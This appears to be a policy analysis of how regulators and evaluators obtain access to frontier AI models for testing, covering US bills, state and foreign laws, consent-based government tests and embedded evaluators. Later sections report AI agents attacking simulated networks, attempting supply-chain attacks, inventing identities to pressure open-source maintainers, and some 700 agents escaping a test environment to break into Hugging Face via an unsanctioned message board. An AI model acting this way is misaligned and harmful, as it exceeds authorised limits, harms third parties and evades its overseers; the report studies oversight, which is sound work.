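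A verifier would be entitled to timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The bill does not define "systems", which could mean the model itself or only the software that stores records and monitors use. A developer could point out that another section, on state laws, expressly mentions access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code". It could argue that Congress would have repeated those words if it meant to give verifiers the same access. The verifier could reply that the same section describes such access as something auditors and evaluators might need. The verifier's reading is stronger, at least for ordinary testing, because verifiers would also be expected under the bill to use benchmarks, which usually require someone to run the model.

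Verifiers are less certain to get fine-tuning and weight-level access. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments. That official could try to require fine-tuning where prompts alone might not reveal the full extent of a dangerous ability. Without such a rule, each verifier would have to show that this access was "reasonably necessary".

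Commerce itself would have no express right to run the model, but the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, check whether the developer had fixed a problem, or examine a change in risk after an incident. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also see the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, which might include transcripts and logs. In the disputed case, Commerce could have a verifier repeat the intrusion tests and could read the results.

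A developer that denied a verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. Because a court can punish defiance of an injunction as contempt, the developer could not simply pay the penalty and keep refusing access.

The bill's emergency power is much stronger than its testing power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight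 or escaping its developer's control.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, normally for at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last up to 90 days, and it could be renewed after new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

For a final order, the Secretary would also have to apply any relevant assessment methods the department had published. But the bill gives the department no right to access the model for this purpose, so the department might depend on a verifier's work or the developer's cooperation. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, so the Secretary might overcome this lack of access by requiring the model to pass a government test. A developer would probably object if the test were not closely related to the emergency.

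LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

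One of its two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is already rewriting it. Her co-author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so she may be able to advance it without him.

The main change is to state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including any duty to give an auditor a model or its weights. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).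 A state could then presumably demand deeper access than the federal law provides, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown of a model after a serious incident, but it would not give the government a way to test models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee and that Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, was drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

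### Mandatory testing at the Department of Energy

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would let the government test models directly. It would create a programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a system would have to take part from the time it took steps to start training.

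On request, the developer would have to provide whatever materials the programme needed. The bill says these may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- its training data;
- the model weights;
- the "interface engine or other implementation", presumably the software needed to run the model;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

The department would offer standardised and classified tests, including attacks by teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, it would arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations. The programme would test for loss of control and scheming. The bill defines scheming as deception by an AI system, including hiding its true capabilities, which covers sandbagging when the model deliberately conceals an ability.

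The bill does not mention fine-tuning, but the department could fine-tune a model itself once it held the weights. A developer might argue that it had to supply materials only for testing the system as built. The bill's purpose of collecting data on dangerous behaviour supports the department's broader reading.

No one could release a covered system without taking part and supplying the requested materials, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill itself would not require a developer to pass the tests before release. If the tests showed that a model could break into company networks, for example, the department would report the risk and recommend ways to contain it.

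The bill also sets no security standard for the weights the department would receive. A central store of several leading models' weights would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. Testing on the developers' own servers would reduce that risk but make the testers more dependent on the companies they were checking.

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) listed no action on the bill after 29 September 2025, when it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill too will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

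### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and it does not expressly give the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services the right to test a model.

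California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state may struggle to detect one. In the disputed case, the state would see the developer's account of the failed intrusion tests but could not use SB 53 to repeat them. It could learn that the account was wrong from an employee, since the law protects whistleblowers, or from documents the Attorney General obtained under general subpoena powers.

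New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The office can collect information and make rules, but the Act does not expressly give it the power to run a model.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further with its annual audits, which give a private auditor access to the developer's materials but no express right to run the model. If the auditor needed to repeat a test to establish whether the developer had followed its framework, it could argue that the model was a necessary "material". That argument would be weaker if the framework required only that the developer perform a test and keep a record of it.

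California also considered voluntary certification. SB 813, introduced in 2025 by the state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private organisations approved by the Attorney General certify AI models. The original version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The organisations could have made testing a condition of certification, but a developer could have refused access by not applying, and one that already suspected its model would fail would have had the least reason to apply.

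### Constitutional objections in the United States

A US law that compelled access to a model would probably face a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotel could be punished for refusing before any neutral decision-maker had reviewed the demand.

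The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a similar weakness. A developer must hand over its materials on request or face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no review beforehand. "Closely regulated" industries have fewer protections against inspection, but in *Patel* the Court counted only four, including firearms dealing and mining, and warned against extending the exception to ordinary businesses. The government might still use that exception to defend the bill, but it would be simpler to amend the bill so that a developer could go to a judge before the fines began, much as a company can contest an FTC demand.

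A developer could argue that a mandatory examination by a licensed private verifier is also a government search, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. The government would reply that the examination is reasonable, because the verifier sees only what its work requires and the developer can impose security rules. Testing a public model through an ordinary paid account would be easier to defend, since the Court held in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985) that an undercover officer's purchase from a shop was not a seizure.

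Developers could also object that their weights are trade secrets, and that taking them requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court recognised trade secrets as property and found that the government could owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data that a company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. But it also held that the government could use and disclose data submitted later without paying, because the company had known those terms when it applied for permission to sell its products.

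The government would compare a powerful AI model to a pesticide, a dangerous product that a company may sell only under certain conditions. Developers would rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. The pesticide comparison is stronger for a model that can attack networks or help make weapons, but Congress has not yet created a general licensing system for frontier models.

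The form of access also affects whether a demand counts as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a rule letting union organisers enter farms was a taking, but distinguished ordinary health and safety inspections. A confidential test on the developer's own servers resembles such an inspection and lets the developer keep its secret. A permanent copy of the weights on a government server is harder to defend, especially without statutory rules on storage and deletion. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but this would not protect the developer from theft by an outsider.

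Even a successful property claim might not stop the testing. The usual remedy for a taking is compensation, and in *Monsanto* the Court refused to block the programme because the company could sue for payment. The cost of compensation could still deter the government, since the weights of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars.

The First Amendment objection that a law may not force a company to speak applies more easily to reports than to model access. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. The state would reply that safety reports contain factual information about a commercial product, and that courts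 let governments require such information more freely.

A developer that lets a regulator run its model does not have to express an opinion. The compelled-speech objection is stronger if the regulator orders the developer to write new software or train a helpful-only version. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case, so the courts did not resolve the argument. With fine-tuning access, a regulator could train the helpful-only version itself and avoid much of the dispute.

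Companies have less protection against self-incrimination in the United States than in the EU. Since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court has denied corporations the Fifth Amendment privilege, so a developer cannot refuse to hand over records on the ground that they would prove it broke the law. Employees can still refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them.

### Laws that already reach running systems

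The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom require an online service to provide information, including information that the service must generate for the purpose. Ofcom can also require remote access to watch the service's algorithms operate in real time, or to view the results of a test that Ofcom has specified. Watching the company operate the system would make it harder for the company to select only favourable results, but Ofcom's staff could not freely change the prompts or tools during a test.

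Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert or carry out an audit, during which its staff may enter business premises and observe tests. It can fine a company that obstructs these powers up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act was written for services such as social media and search engines, and Ofcom can use its powers only for its online safety duties. It could examine whether a chatbot on a covered service gives users illegal content, but would struggle to justify a general test of the model's ability to break into networks.

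The EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission more direct access to the largest online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can require these companies to explain how their algorithms work and how they test them. It can also require access to IT systems and algorithms during an inspection, and order access for continuing supervision with the help of outside experts. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

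The Commission has already used the Act to demand technical access. In January 2025 it required X to provide access to some of its commercial APIs so that investigators could examine content moderation and how posts spread. In May 2024 it also used the Act to order Microsoft to supply missing information about risks from Bing's generative AI features. These powers depend on the service that uses the model, so a model that a company runs only for its own staff would fall outside them, however capable it is.

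Article 74 of the AI Act lets national authorities examine high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing. They get full access to documentation and to training and testing data, through an API where appropriate. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and earlier tests and checks have proved insufficient. Article 77 lets an authority that protects fundamental rights ask for a technical test when documents are not enough to determine whether a system has broken the rules.

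A certification body may get more access to a model than the public authority. For high-risk systems that need outside certification, Annex VII of the AI Act allows the body to run its own tests and, as a last resort, to examine the trained model and its relevant parameters. Few laws give a private examiner access to a model's weights. This right covers only a narrow group of systems, and the EU has delayed the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

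China and South Korea also let regulators inspect AI companies. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers that serve the public to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection and to give "necessary" technical and data support. That wording is broad enough to cover a live test, but it does not mention fine-tuning or weights. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry demand materials and send officials to a company's premises to examine records and other items, but does not expressly let them run or alter the model.

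The table shows who can obtain each kind of access. A dash means the law gives no express power, though a regulator might still argue that the power is implied.

| Law | Documents | Demonstration | Testing | Fine-tuning | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | – | Public version only, as a customer | – | Arguable, as an electronic file |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce and private verifier | Verifier, through "systems" | Verifier, probably | Verifier, if regulations require it | Verifier, if reasonably necessary |
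| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department | Possible with the weights | Energy Department |
| California SB 53 | State | – | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | State | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor; state gets redacted report | – | – | – | – |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Ofcom, including remotely | Company runs tests that Ofcom specifies | – | – |
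| EU Digital Services Act | Commission and auditor | Commission | Commission, through access to systems and algorithms | – | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority | National authority | National authority or certification body | – | Certification body, as a last resort |
| China's interim measures | Regulator | Probably, as technical support | Probably, as technical support | – | – |
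| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry | – | – | – | – |

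## Access that governments have obtained by agreement

There is no public record of any government in Europe or the United States forcing a developer to open a leading AI model for testing. The tests governments ran in 2026 depended on developers' consent, and the UK published the most detailed results.

### The UK's network tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory power to demand models, documents or answers, so it can test only what developers provide. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, AISI got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected technology and security companies. AISI had run the same cyber tests on other models since 2023, so it could measure how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

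One of these tests comes close to showing that a model can break into a company's network. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

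Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can succeed on this network, but they give only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The simulation also lacked active defenders and security software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

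The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. A developer that stopped its own tests at 10 million tokens might honestly report that the model had failed.

The failures are harder to interpret. A regulator that had treated Mythos Preview's failure in April as a limit on the Mythos models would have been wrong within weeks. The model could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. On 13 May AISI reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

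The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance nearly one time in five. The success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in a test reported on 30 April. That result is too close to the older version's 3 of 10 to show which of the two models is better.

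### What a public account would have missed

Ordinary customers could not have run the Mythos tests because Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. Anthropic's selected partners might have been able to repeat the April test. AISI tested a newer version in May, and it needed Anthropic's help to do so unless the partners also had that version.

For models that are on sale, AISI's access differs from a customer's mainly in the safeguards. Customers cannot switch off the developer's cyber-classifiers. AISI "deliberately disables" them in its cyber tests, according to a passage from the institute that the programmer Willison quotes. OpenAI confirms that AISI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to measure the model's underlying capability.

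OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also lists layers of protection for the company's public models, including trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk. A regulator that secretly tested Astra through a paid account might therefore be flagged for its own attack prompts, and would then be testing a more cautious model than most customers use.

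Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's trained refusals in place. AISI's reports do not mention using a helpful-only version in these tests, so some of the failures may have been refusals. The reports also do not mention fine-tuning or inspection of the weights. AISI apparently had grey-box access, which was enough to get these results but not to rule out a hidden ability.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with the cyber classifiers off, to see what the model would do without being told to. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.

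OpenAI had given a different impression in its launch announcement, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship for cyber work, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement left out less flattering independent findings, although OpenAI did include them in the system card, the model's longer technical document. Socket has a commercial interest because it sells protection against supply-chain attacks, but anyone can compare the two documents. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so both findings can be correct. Without AISI's tests, however, the public would have had much less reason to doubt that Astra behaved better than Sol.

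Testing at this depth carries its own risks. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to CyberScoop. They tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainers to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. OpenAI says the instructions named some systems as off limits but did not specify how the models could use the open internet. AISI has since tightened its security and says that work remains. The European Commission would face the same risk if it ordered a provider to switch off safeguards for a test.

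### The US centre and the June order

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce that does not regulate AI companies. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

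According to NIST's official account of the terms, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so the government can use secret knowledge that it could not share with a private evaluator, such as weaknesses in power grids.

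NIST's announcement leaves out the terms that would matter most in a dispute: how much time the testers get, who chooses the version they test, whether a developer can end the agreement, and who decides on publication. It also gives no findings from the 40 evaluations.

A month later, the president added a second route with an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release them to other trusted partners.

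The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer five and still comply. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so only the full period would reach the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The order does not define "access" or mention fine-tuning, weights or versions without safeguards. It does require protection for confidential information and intellectual property.

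The framework also depends on the developer coming forward. A company that believes its model cannot break into a network has little reason to ask the government whether the model is covered. If the company is wrong, the government may not find out until after release. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would probably fall outside the framework.

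The order expressly rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or approval. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but describes the classified benchmarks and the review window as significant new mechanisms. Developers have commercial reasons to take part, because participants will help the government choose which trusted partners get early access, and many developers want to sell to federal agencies.

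The administration has kept the framework confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it gives the government more than the order describes. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accept that some parts may need to stay secret but want to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

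### The White House accord

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, signed on 29 September 2026, does not promise the government access to models. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies commit to internal controls on their models, a team that checks those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and a board committee that receives the reports.

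The outside auditor would assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work, which is a narrower question than what the model can do. The accord does not set a level of access, and it leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) uses "police yourselves" to sum up part of the accord's message to the companies.

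Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Microsoft's chief executive attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had already agreed in May, however, to let CAISI test its models. Meta and Nvidia signed, but neither was among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May. Whether a company signed the accord is therefore not evidence of whether the government can test its models.

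### Mythos in London and Brussels

When AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April, no EU authority had access to the model. In talks with the Commission in May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic offered nothing definite. According to The Decoder, the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or its digital department would receive OpenAI's model. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no specifics when asked how it would keep such a model safe, and he avoided saying whether it had asked for Mythos. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give a powerful hacking tool to an authority that has not decided who will hold it.

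By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, Agence Europe reported. But ENISA had to wait, at least partly because the United States had temporarily halted exports. On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months by then, as Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

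The UK thus had results on one Mythos model about five months before ENISA announced that it was testing the next. That is roughly how long AI cyber capabilities were taking to double, according to AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November was eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, though AISI could not say whether that was a new trend or a single jump.

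Anthropic almost certainly gave ENISA access voluntarily. It offered access before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" without mentioning a legal decision. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows only the Commission, not ENISA, to demand access, so Anthropic could not have been fined under that article for refusing ENISA, although the Commission could still have made its own demand.

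It is harder to tell whether the August powers helped. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, and Anthropic may have preferred to cooperate with ENISA before the Commission tested that power. But Anthropic had made its offer while access was still voluntary, and the export halt is a simpler explanation for the delay. OpenAI had also offered GPT-5.5 Cyber before the powers existed, in May. The clearest effect of the new powers in 2026 was the Commission's formal requests for information.

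In his announcement, Regnier did not say whether Anthropic had removed any of Mythos 5's safeguards for ENISA, how long the access would last or whether ENISA would share its results with the AI Office. If ENISA found that the model could take over a company's network, the AI Office would have a good reason to open its own evaluation. It might then need to make a formal demand for access to repeat the test.

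### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised private evaluators deeper access than any government is publicly known to have received. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give similar access. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its partner, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work.

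Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's". The evaluators would test models and safeguards, observe models during training and follow decisions about how to build and release them. They could also question employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. In the disputed case, an embedded evaluator, unlike an outside tester with only API access, could ask the staff who ran the failed intrusion tests why they stopped when they did.

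The promise could also help the European Commission, whose implementing regulation lets it demand every level of access that a provider gives its employees. If Accenture's staff can work safely inside Anthropic on those terms, Anthropic will find it harder to argue that the Commission's experts could not do the same.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, but says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects to work with several evaluators and that Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each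 one, but it also has more clients to keep happy.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published conditions for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Accenture may fail the condition on other business. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, so a critical report could hurt sales that both companies depend on.

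METR, the non-profit evaluator, would avoid part of this problem. It was in talks to join Anthropic's programme with its own funding, and it says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Evaluators with more access may be less independent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a large body of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. An embedded evaluator that wants to keep its position has a reason to stay on good terms with its host, even if nobody interferes with its tests.

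### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear that findings might reveal trade secrets.

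The report relies mainly on unnamed sources. Two said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. According to one, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind AI companies already use with evaluators. It can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry.

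Both companies disputed parts of this account, but both kept some control. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them, which lets it block reports from the firms whose independence is least proven. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm.

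OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but it does redact confidential information. Evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions, which would tell readers that something was missing but not whether the missing material changed the conclusion. For example, a company may regard the prompts and tools that brought out a dangerous ability as confidential, but another tester cannot repeat the result without them.

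The companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking openly. Another would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, but this would also keep evaluators from comparing two developers' practices at first hand.

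### What consent gives and what it costs

The public terms of these arrangements vary widely, and the deepest promised access comes with unsettled rules on publication.

| Arrangement | Tester | Access described in public | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | UK government | Early access, with cyber classifiers off in some tests | AISI publishes some results; the terms are not public |
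| CAISI's agreements | US government | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Terms not public |
| June executive order | US government | Unspecified access for up to 30 days | Subject to non-disclosure terms |
| White House accord | Outside auditor or evaluator | None specified | No public report required |
| ENISA's access | EU agency | Mythos 5 and OpenAI's latest models; depth unknown | Terms not public |
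| Anthropic and Accenture | Private evaluator | Comparable to an employee's | Under discussion in October 2026 |

The strongest argument for seeking access by agreement is that it is faster than ordering it. AISI reported on Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced it. An order from the AI Office would take longer because other steps must come first. It also could not cover a model still in testing, under the position that the Commission's official described in October.

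Consent can also produce deeper access than a legal demand would at first. OpenAI let AISI test with the classifiers off, which avoided a dispute over whether a classifier was a "technical constraint" under EU rules. Developers may also be more open with a tester when its findings lead to repairs instead of fines. NIST presents its agreements partly as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements".

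The same relationship can make testers cautious. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, acknowledged that when they wrote and redacted their report on the attack on Hugging Face, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators. A government institute has its own budget, but it also depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

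When access depends on the developer's consent, the developer can also influence which version a tester sees and when. AISI's results for two versions of Mythos Preview were a month apart, and only the later version completed Cooling Tower. A developer that supplied an early version and released a later one could truthfully say that the government had tested its model, although the test would provide little information about the released version.

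The biggest weakness of these agreements is that developers can refuse access. None of the published terms oblige a company to continue if it expects an embarrassing result, which is when an independent test matters most. The public record may therefore be skewed towards models whose developers were willing to have them tested. Refusals are hard to count because neither AISI nor CAISI publishes a list of the models it asked for and did not get, and in May the Commission would not say whether it had requested access to Mythos.

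## What logs and documents show: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, coordinating the attack through a message board they had set up without permission.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported their findings on 26 August. The researchers could not run the main model involved, so they learned almost everything from records and conversations with staff.

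### The terms of the investigation

Goyal and colleagues summarize the terms of the investigation: three researchers, six days at OpenAI's offices, seven questions agreed in advance, no querying of the main model, and a right for OpenAI to redact any non-public information. The investigators' report confirms all five, but some need qualifying.

OpenAI at first offered the researchers only two days. After they said that gaps in the data prevented firm conclusions, it invited them back for two more two-day visits. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, but CrowdStrike was working for the company and its lawyers.

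The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

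OpenAI also chose the period the agreement covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later, so The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* is right about the data when it describes a single week, although the agreement covered a longer period.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told the researchers that its own staff could not query the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack. The European Commission's right to employee-level access would therefore not have let it query the model, and it would have needed to demand the weights instead.

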